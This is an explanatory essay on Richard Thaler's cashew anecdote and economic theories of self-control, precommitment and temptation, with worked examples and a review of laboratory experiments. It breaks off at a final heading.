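# Thaler's cashews: why removing a tempting option can make people better off

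## The dinner party and the rule it seemed to break

The American economist Richard Thaler tells of a dinner party in the 1970s at which he took a bowl of cashews away from guests who were busily eating them. The guests, who were also economists, were glad, but then noticed that their reaction contradicted their own theory. In that theory, a person who chooses sensibly can ignore an unwanted option, so losing one should never be a gain. Thaler later won the 2017 Nobel prize in economics, and the cashews became a stock example of the puzzle of why people sometimes want fewer options. Economists have two main explanations. One is that a far-sighted part of a person is in conflict with a short-sighted part, and the other is that resisting temptation is itself unpleasant. They also disagree about whether the guests ended up better off.

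### Who took the nuts away

Thaler has told the story many times, with few changes. *From Cashews to Nudges* (2018), the published version of his Nobel lecture, describes a dinner he hosted for fellow graduate students at the University of Rochester. He put out a large bowl of cashews to go with drinks while the food cooked, and the group soon ate half of it. Worried about everyone's appetite and waistline, Thaler left the bowl in the kitchen pantry. When he came back, the group thanked him.

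In an extract from *Nudge* (2008), their popular book on how the presentation of options affects choice, Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worry only about the dinner, not about waistlines. They add that Thaler sneaked a few more nuts on the way to the kitchen. Judging by the account in Chicago Booth Magazine's *A Bowl of Cashews with Professor Richard H. Thaler* (2015), the version in Thaler's memoir *Misbehaving* (2015) is much the same, but with cocktails instead of wine. In *Follow the Anomalies*, an episode of the radio programme and podcast Hidden Brain, Thaler has the guests say, "Oh, thank God you got rid of those cashews."

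The accounts differ on one important point, who decided to remove the nuts. In *Nudge*, and at the start of the lecture, Thaler acts alone and the guests thank him afterwards. A few pages into the lecture, he says that "we" put the nuts in the pantry. Hersh Shefrin, the economist with whom Thaler later built a model of self-control, gives the guests a larger role in VoxEU's *Richard Thaler Nobel laureate*, a tribute written after the prize. Shefrin, who does not claim to have been there, writes that the guests realised they were spoiling their dinner, could not stop, and "begged" Thaler to take the bowl away.

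This matters because economists usually infer what people prefer, and often what is good for them, from what they choose. This approach is called revealed preference. A menu, in this context, is the set of options from which a person will later choose. Guests who beg the host to remove the nuts have picked a smaller menu over a larger one that contains it, and if they strictly prefer the smaller one, they have a preference for commitment. Guests who only thank the host afterwards haven't chosen between menus, so a strict believer in revealed preference could dismiss their thanks as mere talk. The version Thaler usually tells is therefore the weaker evidence for the point he draws from it.

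Neither version is strong evidence. It was one dinner, and Thaler, whose career it helped to launch, was still retelling the story forty years later. He describes the stories he collected in those years as "a collection of anecdotes without a hint of data", which seems fair. The story is useful because it raises a clear question, which would be equally good if he had invented the party.

It is less clear where the story first appeared in print. It is usually credited to the paper on self-control that Thaler wrote with Shefrin, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1981. I think it more likely appeared in an article Thaler wrote alone, *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice* (1980). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awards the economics prize, says Thaler first laid out his plan for bringing psychology into economics in that article. One of the founding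 stories would fit there, but that isn't direct evidence that it appeared there. The dates don't settle the question either, because a working-paper version of the joint paper, Shefrin and Thaler's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977), circulated three years before the solo article. The story was certainly in print by 2008, in *Nudge*, some thirty years after the party.

### The rule

The guests seemed to break a principle that Thaler states in the lecture as an axiom: people always prefer more choices to fewer. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say more carefully that more options can never make you worse off, because you can always turn them down. Only the second version follows from standard theory, and it can be proved in one line.

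Let u(x) be the utility of an option x, meaning a number that is higher the more the person likes x. Suppose that a menu is worth exactly as much as the best thing on it:

V(A) = max u(x), over all x in A.

If a larger menu B contains everything in A, the best option in A is also available in B. The best option in B is therefore at least as good, so V(B) ≥ V(A).

In the theory, adding options to a menu never makes it worse, but doesn't always make it better. If the person would never pick the extra options, the menu's value, V, stays the same. So the theory allowed the guests to be sorry or indifferent when the bowl was removed, but not happy.

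The proof is so short that the only way to reject its conclusion is to reject the formula it starts from, which combines four assumptions.

- There is one chooser. Nobody else's behaviour depends on what is on the menu.
- The chooser ranks the options the same way beforehand, when judging the menu, as at the moment of choice.
- Choosing is costless. Shefrin stresses this one: in the standard theory people optimise without effort, so a guest who thinks that more cashews would be a mistake simply does something else.
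- Options that the person leaves unchosen have no effect. A bowl of nuts that a guest doesn't touch is worth the same to that guest as no bowl at all.

Each of these is false some of the time, and the first is false so often that a whole branch of economics studies those cases. In a game, where the outcome for each person depends on what the others do, perfectly rational people can gain by losing an option. For example, Anna and Ben are driving towards a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Ben is slightly ahead, so he decides first whether to cross. Crossing first is worth 3 to either driver, letting the other go first is worth 1, a collision is worth minus 10, and if both wait they get nothing. If Ben crosses, Anna's best reply is to stop. Ben knows this, so he crosses, and Anna gets 1. But if Ben can see that Anna's brakes have failed, he knows they will collide if he crosses. He therefore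 waits, and Anna gets 3 instead of 1 because she has lost the option of stopping.

The proof still holds here, because for any given decision by Ben, Anna does at least as well with brakes as without them. She gained only because her broken brakes changed what Ben did. A guest alone with the bowl of cashews is not in a game, since nobody else is there to react to the guest's options, so the rule ought to hold for that guest. A group of guests around one bowl might be in a game, a possibility discussed below.

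### From 7:15 to 7:30

Thaler and Sunstein describe the guests' preferences at 7:15, just before the bowl was removed. The guests' first choice was to eat a few more nuts, their second was to eat no more, and their last was to eat them all, because that would ruin dinner. But if the nuts had stayed on the table, the group would have finished them by 7:30.

We can score the guests' options as 2 for a few more nuts, 1 for no more, and 0 for the whole bowl, where the numbers show only the order of preference. By the formula, the menu with the bowl on the table is worth 2, because its best option is worth 2. Without the bowl, the guests can only eat no more, so the menu is worth 1 and they should have minded the change. But they were on course to finish the bowl, so when Thaler took it away, they got their second choice instead of their third.

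Under the formula, a menu is worth as much as the best option on it, but the guests seem to have valued it by the option they expected to end up with. The two values are the same if the ranking people hold at 7:15 still governs what they do at 7:30. That is the second assumption on the list, and it fails here. Economists call the pattern dynamic inconsistency: a person ranks A above B beforehand and then, with no new information, chooses B over A when the time comes. Thaler and Sunstein give the example of someone who says on Saturday morning that they would rather exercise than watch television, then spends the afternoon on the couch watching football. The condition about new information excludes sensible changes of plan, such as finishing the cashews because smoke had poured out of the oven at 7:20.

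The guests most wanted a few more nuts and then dinner. Removing the bowl did not give them that, but a smaller bowl would have. Thaler says in the lecture that with more foresight he would have brought out the right number of nuts to begin with and let everyone eat until they were gone. A guest cannot simply choose "a few more" at 7:15, because that means eating some then and stopping later, and stopping depends on what the guest decides at 7:25.

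This reconstruction has two weaknesses. First, the bowl was no longer on the table at 7:30, so the claim that the guests would have finished the nuts is a forecast based on how fast they ate the first half. It's a good forecast, but nobody saw them choose the option they had ranked last. Second, Thaler and Sunstein attribute the ranking to "the group", but each guest had their own ranking, and some may have been quite happy to fill up on nuts.

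Thaler and Sunstein also ask whether the group really changed its mind. A guest could reach for the last handful while agreeing that it is a mistake. Revealed preference has trouble accounting for this guest, because reaching for the nuts suggests a preference for finishing the bowl, while the guest's comments fifteen minutes earlier suggested the opposite.

### Duller explanations

We should check whether a more ordinary explanation fits the cashew story before giving up an assumption of standard theory. Nobody ran an experiment on the party, so this check relies on reasoning from the story as its tellers give it.

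Politeness could explain why the guests thanked their host for taking the nuts away, but it explains their next conversation less well. In Thaler's tellings, they went straight on to discuss how they could possibly be happy that the nuts were gone, which would be a strange thing to discuss if they were faking their happiness. If Shefrin's version is right, the guests begged their host to take the nuts away, and politeness doesn't explain that because begging would have been rude.

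A more interesting possibility is that the guests were in a game after all. They shared one bowl, and any nut that one guest left, another would eat. Each guest therefore had a reason to eat quickly, even if their tastes never changed, because the nuts might be gone if they waited. Such a race can leave everyone worse off, as when fishing boats empty a lake, and everyone may then welcome a rule that stops it.

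Cashews differ from fish in that only the nuts I eat spoil my dinner. If I stop, the others can finish them and my appetite will be the same as if Thaler had taken the bowl away. So a guest with steady tastes could get the full benefit of removal at any moment just by not eating. The race explains why the guests ate so fast, but not why anyone was glad when it ended, unless they minded what other people ate. They may have envied the others, wanted company with an appetite at dinner, or felt for the cook. Those motives are real, but much weaker than the relief in the story.

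Thaler moved the nuts to the pantry, a short walk away, where a determined guest could still have got them but would have been seen rummaging in the host's cupboards. He therefore made eating them less attractive rather than impossible, which the usual telling of the story misses. This is why precommitment is usually defined as acting now to remove *or penalise* an option that one expects to be tempted by later. But making an option less attractive can't help a standard chooser any more than removing it can, because every option is then worth the same as before or less, and so is the best of them. If anything, the pantry makes the puzzle stranger, because guests who would have eaten half a bowl of nuts at arm's length did not want them enough to cross a room. Thaler remarks that more tempting nuts might have called for a more binding measure, such as flushing them down the toilet.

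The last of the dull explanations comes from Thaler and Sunstein, who say that understanding the episode requires mindlessness as well as temptation. People who are talking and drinking eat what is in front of them without deciding to. On this view, the guests felt no conflict about the nuts because they weren't thinking about them, and moving the bowl meant they didn't have to pay attention. This slightly relaxes the assumption that choosing takes no effort, and it probably explains some of what happened in Rochester. But it doesn't fit the guests Shefrin describes, who knew what they were doing and kept eating anyway.

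## Changing tastes and the planner-doer model

At 7:15 the guests ranked eating all the cashews last, but they would probably have eaten them all by 7:30. Economists already had a theory of such reversals when the party took place. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Robert Strotz (1956) asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan for the future will keep to it if everything turns out as expected. He concluded that people generally won't, and that those who expect this will do something about it in advance.

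### Why plans come apart

Strotz imagined a person with a fixed stock to consume over some period, much as the guests had one bowl of nuts for the evening. Consumption at date t gives the person utility u at that date. At the present date, τ, they multiply this utility by a weight λ(t − τ), which depends on how far away t is. They then choose the plan with the highest weighted total.

People can depart from their plans when the weight they give a date depends on how far away it is, because that distance shrinks as time passes. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on 26 September. If you give that day more weight because it is your birthday, you have no reason to change your plan later, since the date of your birthday is fixed. If you give it more weight as it gets closer, you may drink more champagne that day than you had planned.

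Strotz proved that a person will confirm their earlier plans at every later date only if the weights have the form

λ(t − τ) = k^(t − τ), where k is a constant.

This is exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. The relative weight of two future dates s and t is then k^(s − t), which doesn't depend on today's date. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958 will therefore choose the same division in 1957. With any other discount function, the relative weights shift as time passes, and the person has a reason to revise the plan.

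Strotz supposed that most people start life with a discount function that overvalues whatever is close. Hersh Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, gives the example of someone who, on 1 January, values $1.20 on 28 January the same as $1 on 25 January. On 25 January, they want $2 to wait the same three days. Thaler uses himself as an example in the preface to Thaler and Imas's *The Winner's Curse* (2025). When the publisher proposed a new edition, Thaler suggested adding new material and wasn't much worried about the work, because it was a year or so away.

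Impatience alone does not produce this pattern. An exponential discounter can be impatient enough to eat the whole bowl and ruin their dinner, but they would have planned to do so and would be annoyed with a host who took the nuts away.

### Ulysses and the guest who refuses the first nut

Strotz opened the paper with Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship onto the rocks. Ulysses orders his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. This is precommitment, and Strotz gave other examples. People joined Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid little interest but locked up their money until December. Strotz took his own nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. He also counted joining the army and marriage "for the sake of 'settling down'" as precommitments. He expected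 people to regret these commitments later, at least for a moment, since otherwise they would not have needed them.

Strotz was puzzled that people don't precommit more often. He reasoned that people don't know what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

A person who can't precommit can still work out which plans they would actually carry out and choose the best of those. Strotz called this consistent planning. The idea has lasted, but his formula for it was wrong, as the economist Robert Pollak showed with a counterexample in 1968.

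An example that Shefrin takes from the economist Peter Hammond fits the cashews well. A guest arrives at the party with the 7:15 ranking, preferring a few nuts to none and none to all. Once the guest starts eating, the order becomes all, a few, none. A naive guest starts eating, intending to stop, and finishes the bowl. A guest who foresees this eats none. If the host instead puts out a bowl too small to overeat from, the far-sighted guest eats a few. Both rankings put a few above none, so by either ranking this guest is better off for having lost an option.

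A guest like this needs a different formula for the value of a menu. Let u be the guest's utility beforehand and v the guest's utility at the moment of choice. The menu is then worth

W(A) = u(x), where x is the option in A with the highest v.

Adding an option to A can change x to something that u ranks lower, so a larger menu can be worth less.

Thaler's actual intervention is a harder case than the small bowl. The guests would have eaten all the nuts, but they ate no more after he removed the bowl. This outcome was better by their earlier ranking but worse by their ranking while they were eating. Strotz had no way to choose between the two rankings. He wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and he thought the ethical questions this raises might be unanswerable.

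Thaler and Shefrin saw a gap in Strotz's model. It treats the guest at 7:15 and the guest at 7:30 as two people with different tastes, and doesn't explain why the earlier one should win. In their 1977 working paper, they complained that Strotz and others had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without dealing with the essence of the problem, self-control. The model also can't explain the party guest who reaches for the last handful while agreeing that it is a mistake, because it gives him only one ranking of his options at any one moment.

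### One planner and many doers

Shefrin and Thaler's solution was to put the conflict inside a single moment. Their model divides a person's life into periods, with a separate doer in charge of consumption in each. The doer of period t cares only about what the person consumes in period t. There is also one planner, who lasts the whole time and consumes nothing. The planner values the utilities of all the doers and faces a lifetime budget:

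maximise V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), subject to c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ Y.

Here c is consumption in a period, Z is the utility of that period's doer, and Y is lifetime income, with interest left out for simplicity. Left alone, the first doer would keep spending as long as it brought any pleasure, even if that used up all of Y, and later doers would get only what was left.

The planner has two ways to prevent this. One is a rule that limits what the doer can access, such as a locked savings account or a smaller bowl. The other is to make the doer feel guilty. The parameter θ measures guilt in the doer's utility function, Z(c, θ). Raising θ makes the doer consume less but also enjoy the consumption less. Thaler compares guilt to a tax on each bite.

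In the 1981 article, Thaler and Shefrin compared this conflict to the one between a firm's owners and its managers. Economists call it a principal-agent problem, in which one party depends on the work of another who has different aims. An owner can give employees rules, such as a cap on travel expenses, or incentives, such as a bonus for keeping expenses low. Rules correspond to the planner's commitments, and incentives correspond to guilt. The comparison is imperfect because a $100 bonus moves money from the owner to the employee, while guilt reduces the doer's pleasure without transferring it to anyone. This makes the planner worse off too, since the planner cares about the doer's pleasure.

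This invented example compares the two tools. A bowl holds six handfuls of cashews. The first handful gives the doer who eats it 6 units of pleasure, and each further handful gives one unit less than the one before. Dinner is worth 24 units to the later doer, minus 6 for each handful eaten after the second. The planner adds up the two doers' utilities. A doer stops eating when the next handful would bring no net pleasure.

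| Arrangement | Handfuls eaten | Nuts, after guilt | Dinner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bowl, no control | 6 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| No nuts | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Full bowl, guilt of 4 per handful | 2 | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Two handfuls served | 2 | 11 | 24 | 35 |

With no control, the doer eats all the nuts and dinner is worthless. Removing the nuts raises the total from 21 to 24, so the planner prefers to have them removed. Guilt of 4 per handful does better than removal. The first two handfuls are still worth 2 and 1 after guilt, but the third is worth nothing, so the doer stops. No other whole-number level of guilt does as well, because with less guilt the doer eats more nuts and enjoys dinner less, while more guilt takes away more of the pleasure of eating the nuts.

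Serving only two handfuls leaves the eating and the dinner unchanged but removes the guilt, so the total rises by 8, the amount that guilt over two handfuls had subtracted. This is why Thaler remarked that he should have brought out the right number of nuts in the first place.

Thaler argues that people generally combine rules with guilt, even though guilt takes away much more enjoyment, because a suitable rule may be unavailable or too inflexible. Suppose the oven breaks and there is no dinner. Guests given two handfuls now get a total of 11, while guests with a full bowl can stop feeling guilty, eat all the cashews and get 21. A host who isn't sure about the oven might sensibly put out three or four handfuls and rely on guilt to keep the guests from eating too many.

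### Pensions as a smaller bowl

Thaler and Shefrin were more interested in saving than in snacks, and their model's prediction about saving differs from the standard one. Suppose an employee saves $3,000 a year, and the employer starts paying $2,000 of the employee's salary into a pension. In standard theory, the employee was already saving the amount they wanted, so they cut their own saving to $1,000 and the total stays the same.

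In the planner-doer model, saving out of take-home pay requires willpower, but saving through a pension doesn't, because the doer can't touch the money. With the pension, the planner needs willpower only to save the last $1,000. If each extra dollar of restraint is more painful than the one before, as Shefrin assumes, the planner will save a bit more than that. Total saving then exceeds $3,000, so the drop in private saving does not fully offset the pension.

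The timing of income should matter for the same reason. Shefrin works through a case in which a person lives for three periods, has 50 units of lifetime income and earns no interest. If the income arrives evenly, they spend 16.67 in each period, with no need for willpower. If the income is instead 12.5 when young, 35.5 in middle age and 2 when old, a standard consumer would still spend 16.67 in each period. Shefrin's consumer spends 11.65, then 33.88, and has only 4.47 for old age, because saving more out of a large income in middle age is too unpleasant. A compulsory pension would help this person by making the income arrive more evenly.

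A 2014 study of Danish savings records by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues bears on the pension prediction. Employers' automatic pension contributions raised people's total saving substantially. Tax subsidies, which work only if people act on them, mostly led savers to move money from one account to another, and each dollar of subsidy added about one cent to total saving. As Thaler and Shefrin would expect, people did not fully offset the automatic contributions by saving less elsewhere. But Chetty and colleagues classed about 85 per cent of people as passive savers, and someone who never looks at their payslip will also fail to offset a pension, without any inner struggle. The Danish result is therefore clearer evidence against the standard theory than for the planner-doer model.

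### The model that more economists use

Most economists who study self-control use a different model, which is closer to Strotz. Pollak and Edmund Phelps introduced its discount function in 1968, and David Laibson developed it in the 1990s. A person judges a stream of consumption by

U = u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + δ³u(c₃) + …],

where period 0 is now. The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting. The factor β, between 0 and 1, is an extra penalty on everything that isn't happening now. It cancels out when the person compares two future dates, but not when one of the dates is today. If β is 1, the person is a standard exponential discounter.

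In the invented cashew example, suppose β is ½ and δ is 1. The day before, the guest expects the third handful to bring 4 units of pleasure and take away 6 at dinner. β halves both numbers, so the loss is still larger and the guest plans to stop at two handfuls. At the table, the 4 units are immediate and β halves only the dinner loss, to 3, so the guest eats the third handful. The fourth would bring 3 units and a discounted loss of 3, so the guest stops at three, one handful more than planned. The guest would finish the bowl only if β were below 1/6. A doer, who gives the future no weight, has a β of zero and would finish it.

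Thaler says economists have adopted the beta-delta model more widely than the planner-doer model partly because it is more "portable". A researcher can add β to an existing model of saving or job search without changing anything else, whereas the planner-doer model needs a second decision-maker and a theory of guilt. Convenience is a reasonable basis for choosing a research tool, but it doesn't show which model correctly explains the guests' behavior.

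Shefrin thinks economists were wrong to favour the beta-delta model over the planner-doer model. He argues that people in the beta-delta model are still rational agents who deliberate quickly and without effort. They can bind themselves or plan around their future behaviour, but they can't use willpower to resist temptation. He also argues that the evidence of the past three decades fits the planner-doer model better. He is right that the beta-delta model leaves out willpower, but he is not a neutral judge of his own model.

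### Is there really a planner?

An obvious objection to the model is that nobody has two people inside them. Saying that a guest's planner wanted to stop eating and the doer wanted to keep eating may just be a colourful way of saying that the guest was torn.

Shefrin and Thaler described their method as "modeling man as an organization". They used the analogy to borrow the theory that economists had already built for firms, and never claimed that a person was really two people. On this view, the planner can be a fiction as long as it leads to predictions, such as the one about pensions, that don't follow from saying "the guest was torn".

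Some of the model's admirers defend it more boldly, by linking it to psychology and neuroscience. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics* (2017), calls it an early example of the two-system models now common in those fields. Shefrin identifies the doer with fast, automatic thinking and the planner with slow, deliberate thinking, and places the doer's impulses in the brain's limbic system and the planner's restraint in the prefrontal cortex. This defence is less convincing, because even if the brain runs two kinds of process, it doesn't follow that one responds only to the present while the other fairly weighs up a whole life. Shefrin accepts that slow thinking is not perfectly rational, and treats the planner's calculations as a guide to what sensible rules of thumb would look like.

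The fiction supplies the answer that Strotz lacked. The planner has the same ranking at 7:15 and at 7:30, so the earlier ranking takes priority because it is the planner's, not because it is earlier. But Thaler and Shefrin built this answer into the model by defining the planner as the part that values every period, and a defender of the doer could ask why that part should decide.

Guilt causes a different problem, because it doesn't account for the strain of resisting. In the example, a guest who would feel 6 units of guilt per handful eats nothing and so feels no guilt. The total is 24, the same as with no nuts in the house, even though most people who have sat beside a full bowl all evening without touching it would say it was a strain.

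Shefrin and Thaler changed the model in 1988 so that restraint is more unpleasant when there is more to resist. Shefrin counts this among their most important revisions. Under the revised model, nuts can make a guest's evening less enjoyable even if the guest never eats them. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer later built this idea into a theory that doesn't divide a person into two selves.

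## Temptation as a cost, and experiments on giving up options

In Strotz's model, guests gain from a smaller menu only if they would otherwise have given in. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory (*Temptation and Self-Control*, 2001), guests who would have resisted can gain too, even though their preferences stay the same all evening.

### The cost of leaving the nuts alone

Gul and Pesendorfer give the example of a woman choosing a restaurant for lunch. In the morning, she would rather have a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. If she prefers a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish to one that serves both, the hamburger tempts her. If she also prefers the restaurant that serves both to one that serves only hamburgers, she expects to resist, since having the vegetarian dish on the menu would be worth nothing to her if she were never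 going to order it. An economist can therefore detect both temptation and self-control from her choices between menus alone.

The theory values a menu A by the formula

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u is the person's ranking when committed, so u(x) is the value of a menu with only x on it. The function v measures how tempting each option is at the moment of choice. The person compromises between the two by picking the option with the highest u + v. If that option is x, the menu is worth u(x) minus the self-control cost, which is the gap between v(x) and the v of the most tempting option on the menu. This cost is zero when the person takes the most tempting option. If every option is equally tempting, the cost is always zero, and the formula gives the standard value of a menu.

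These invented numbers apply the formula to the cashews, once with a very tempting bowl and once with a milder one.

| Option | u | v, very tempting bowl | v, milder bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few nuts | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| No nuts | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole bowl | 2 | 12 | 6 |

With the very tempting bowl, u + v is 13 for eating a few nuts, 8 for eating none and 14 for eating the whole bowl. The guests therefore eat all the nuts, and the menu is worth 14 − 12 = 2. Without the nuts, the menu is worth 8, so the guests are glad when the nuts are removed, as Strotz would have predicted.

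With the milder bowl, u + v is 13 for a few nuts and 8 for each of the other options, so the guests stop at a few. But the menu is worth only 13 − 6 = 7, because the nuts they eat are worth 10 and resisting the rest lowers that by 3. They would still rather have no nuts at all, which is worth 8, even though they would stop at a few. A small bowl is again best, worth the full 10, because it leaves them nothing to resist.

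With the other numbers fixed, the guests want the nuts removed whenever the bowl's temptation, v, is above 5, but they finish the bowl only if v is above 11. Between 5 and 11, they would not finish the bowl but would still be glad that Thaler took it away.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a guest can rank the whole bowl last and then eat it without being dynamically inconsistent, because the guest ranks combinations of a menu and a choice from it. With the very tempting bowl on the table, stopping at a few nuts would have a self-control cost of 9 and leave the guest with 1, while finishing the bowl gives 2. The guest holds this ranking at both 7:15 and 7:30, and both times objects to having that bowl on the table.

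Strotz's model is the limiting case in which resisting temptation becomes too hard. If we triple every v in the milder example, u + v becomes 19 for a few nuts and 20 for the bowl, and the guests give in. As the multiplier grows, people eventually always choose the most tempting option, whatever they think of it beforehand. In that limit nobody resists, so removing a tempting option helps only people who expected to give in.

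### What the theory rules out

Gul and Pesendorfer derived their formula from four axioms about how a person ranks menus. Three adapt standard assumptions about choice under risk, and the fourth, Set Betweenness, is new. It requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. In the milder cashew example, a menu whose only option is a few nuts is worth 10, one whose only option is the whole bowl is worth 2, and one with both options is worth 7. For a standard chooser, the combined menu would be just as good as the better of the two.

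Set Betweenness allows only a simple kind of temptation, in which only the most tempting option on the menu makes the person worse off. Suppose a guest intends to eat nothing before dinner, and resisting cashews has a self-control cost of 3, as does resisting crisps. Under the formula, resisting both also has a cost of 3. If the cost is instead 5, because two bowls are harder to ignore than one, the menu with both snacks is worse than a menu with either one alone, which violates the axiom.

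It also fails for a guest who isn't sure that dinner will be edible and so prefers having a choice to any fixed plan. Guilt can make it fail in the other direction, because a guest might rather be served the whole bowl with no alternative than eat it knowing that they could have declined. Gul and Pesendorfer knew that temptation could take more complicated forms, but they excluded these to stay close to the standard model, so that temptation alone would explain any difference in behaviour.

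### The planner and the doer return

Gul and Pesendorfer's guest is one person but has two rankings at 7:30. The ranking u + v determines what the guest eats, and v determines how unpleasant it is to leave the rest. Roland Bénabou and Marek Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, saw this as the old inner conflict in a new form and proved that a conflict between a planner and a doer can produce exactly the same ranking of menus.

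In their version, the doer cares only about v and the planner cares about u + v. Each spends effort to get its way, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. With the milder bowl, the planner values a few nuts at 13 and the bowl at 8, so it has 5 at stake. The doer values the bowl at 6 and a few nuts at 3, so it has 3 at stake. In equilibrium, they spend effort in proportion to their stakes, and the doer wins with probability 3/8. Judged by u, the menu is then worth

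5/8 × 10 + 3/8 × 2 = 7,

the same as before. This works for any menu, because the chance of giving in always equals the self-control cost divided by the amount of u that the person would lose by giving in.

The two theories therefore assign the same value to every menu but predict different behavior. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, the guests stop at a few nuts every time and find stopping unpleasant. In Bénabou and Pycia's, the guests finish the bowl on three evenings out of eight, and they want it removed because of this risk.

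The match depends on leaving the effort of the struggle out of the guest's welfare. Bénabou and Pycia leave it out because they assume that, beforehand, the person cares only about what they end up choosing. That is a strange assumption for a model in which conflict takes effort. In the example, the planner and the doer together exert about 1.9 units of effort, and subtracting this would cut the value of the menu from 7 to about 5.1.

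Their model can also explain why moving the bowl to the pantry was enough. They assume that a visible cue strengthens the doer, so the odds of giving in rise in proportion to how noticeable the temptation is. If putting the nuts out of sight halves those odds, the menu is worth about 8.2, slightly more than having no nuts in the house. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, moving the bowl makes no difference unless it changes u or v.

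After this proof, whether a person is one self or two is largely a matter of description. We can't tell from menu choices alone whether people who want an option removed would have resisted it, though that is still a factual question.

### Paying to lose an option

Even people with stable preferences may abandon a plan if the future is uncertain, so they would want to keep their options open. People who expect to be tempted would instead want to give up the tempting ones. Casari (2009), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment*, used this difference to find out why people reverse their choices.

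Casari's subjects chose between $100 two days after a given date and $110 some days later. According to Lipman and Pesendorfer's survey of the field, *Temptation* (2011), 65 per cent of them reversed their choice, taking the $100 when the date was near but preferring to wait for the $110 when it was further off. Casari then let these people commit to the later payment instead of choosing again when the time came. When commitment was free, 61.5 per cent took it, but only 17.9 per cent did when it cost $2.

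Casari concluded that changing preferences explain the reversals better than uncertainty does. The response to the free offer supports this, but the drop in demand at $2 suggests that many people only slightly preferred commitment. Some may have had no preference, since a person who doesn't care either way might accept a free offer. Others may have wanted to settle the matter. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes an experiment on privacy choices in which most people in the control group decided immediately, although waiting was free. One explanation it offers is that they wanted to "get it over with".

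Lipman and Pesendorfer also mention the economist Jawwad Noor's objection that people may have good reasons to treat near and distant dates differently. For example, someone who is short of cash this week but expects to have more next month would choose differently for the two dates without changing their mind.

In *Temptation and Commitment in the Laboratory* (2010), Houser, Schunk and colleagues used a more immediate temptation. Their subjects spent up to two hours counting the ones in strings of digits, and could earn $15 for finishing. After half an hour, a screen with three options began to appear from time to time. Subjects could keep counting, give up and surf the internet for the rest of the session, or remove the internet option for good, sometimes for a small fee, and keep counting.

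A substantial fraction of subjects paid to remove the internet option, but some did so only after resisting it at least once without paying. The models that Houser and colleagues tested predict that a person who resists once without committing will do the same the next time. The subjects had already had half an hour to learn how dull the task was, so surprise at the boredom probably doesn't explain the delay. Houser and colleagues suggest that willpower may run down with use, which would make the internet harder to resist as the evening went on. Gul and Pesendorfer's basic model can't describe this change because it has only one moment of choice.

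### The story almost nobody read

To find out whether people who want an option removed would have resisted it, an experimenter has to leave it on the menu against their wishes. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, did this with 120 subjects at New York University.

Each subject wrote down a strange event from their life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The subjects then had to spend 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, at random moments, the computer prompted them to enter the last number they had seen, and they earned $2 for each correct answer. Subjects who read the chosen story during the task gave up payment for one of the five answers.

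Before the task, the subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a choice during the task. They also said whether they would pay up to 50 cents, or work up to ten extra minutes, to get a menu they had ranked higher. Toussaert used these answers to reclassify people who would do neither. The table gives the main groups.

| Ranking of menus | Interpretation | By ranking | By willingness to pay |
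|---|---|---|---|
| No story, then choice, then story | Tempted, expects to resist | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| No story, then choice and story tied | Tempted, expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Choice first | Wants flexibility | 34.2% | about 17% |
| No story and choice tied, then story | Not tempted | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| No story, then story, then choice | Fears guilt | 6.7% | 8.3% |

If people had ranked the menus at random, about 7.7 per cent would have given the first ranking. Only three subjects gave the second, which Strotz's model predicts for people who want commitment.

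Toussaert gave half the subjects the choice menu regardless of how they had ranked the menus, and assigned menus to the rest by a lottery that favoured the menus they had ranked higher. As a result, 27 of the 43 people who had ranked the menus in the first way had to face the temptation. Only one of them read the story, compared with a quarter of the other subjects who had the choice.

A small risk of giving in could still explain why these people wanted the story removed, as in Bénabou and Pycia's model. Toussaert notes that the economists Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman later proved more generally that uncertainty about future temptation can reproduce any menu ranking that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's theory. If the risk was the reason, people who thought they were more likely to read the story should have paid more to remove it, but they didn't. Those who were curious about the story paid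 an average of 20 cents, compared with 7 cents for those who weren't, and the link with curiosity remained after Toussaert accounted for how likely they thought they were to give in.

This supports the idea of a self-control cost, but the evidence comes from only 43 people and involves very small sums. The average payment was also close to what people could expect to lose by reading the story, so the amounts alone can't rule out the risk explanation.

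Toussaert also looked for signs of the cost in people's work. Of those with no access to the story, 51.7 per cent answered all five questions correctly, compared with 32.2 per cent of those who had the choice. People's rankings had influenced which menu they got. After Toussaert corrected for this, the gap was about the same size but only marginally significant.

The experiment gives less support to Set Betweenness. In the original ranking, at least 49 of the 120 subjects violated the axiom by placing the choice menu strictly first or strictly last. After Toussaert took willingness to pay into account, at least 30 did. The theory describes one large group well, but nearly as many people initially wanted to keep their options open as wanted the story removed.

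The setting probably encouraged self-control. Participants could easily see what they would lose by reading the story, the task needed constant attention, and the session took less than two hours. A bowl of cashews within reach during a long, idle conversation may be harder to resist.

### Burgers, turkey and later tests

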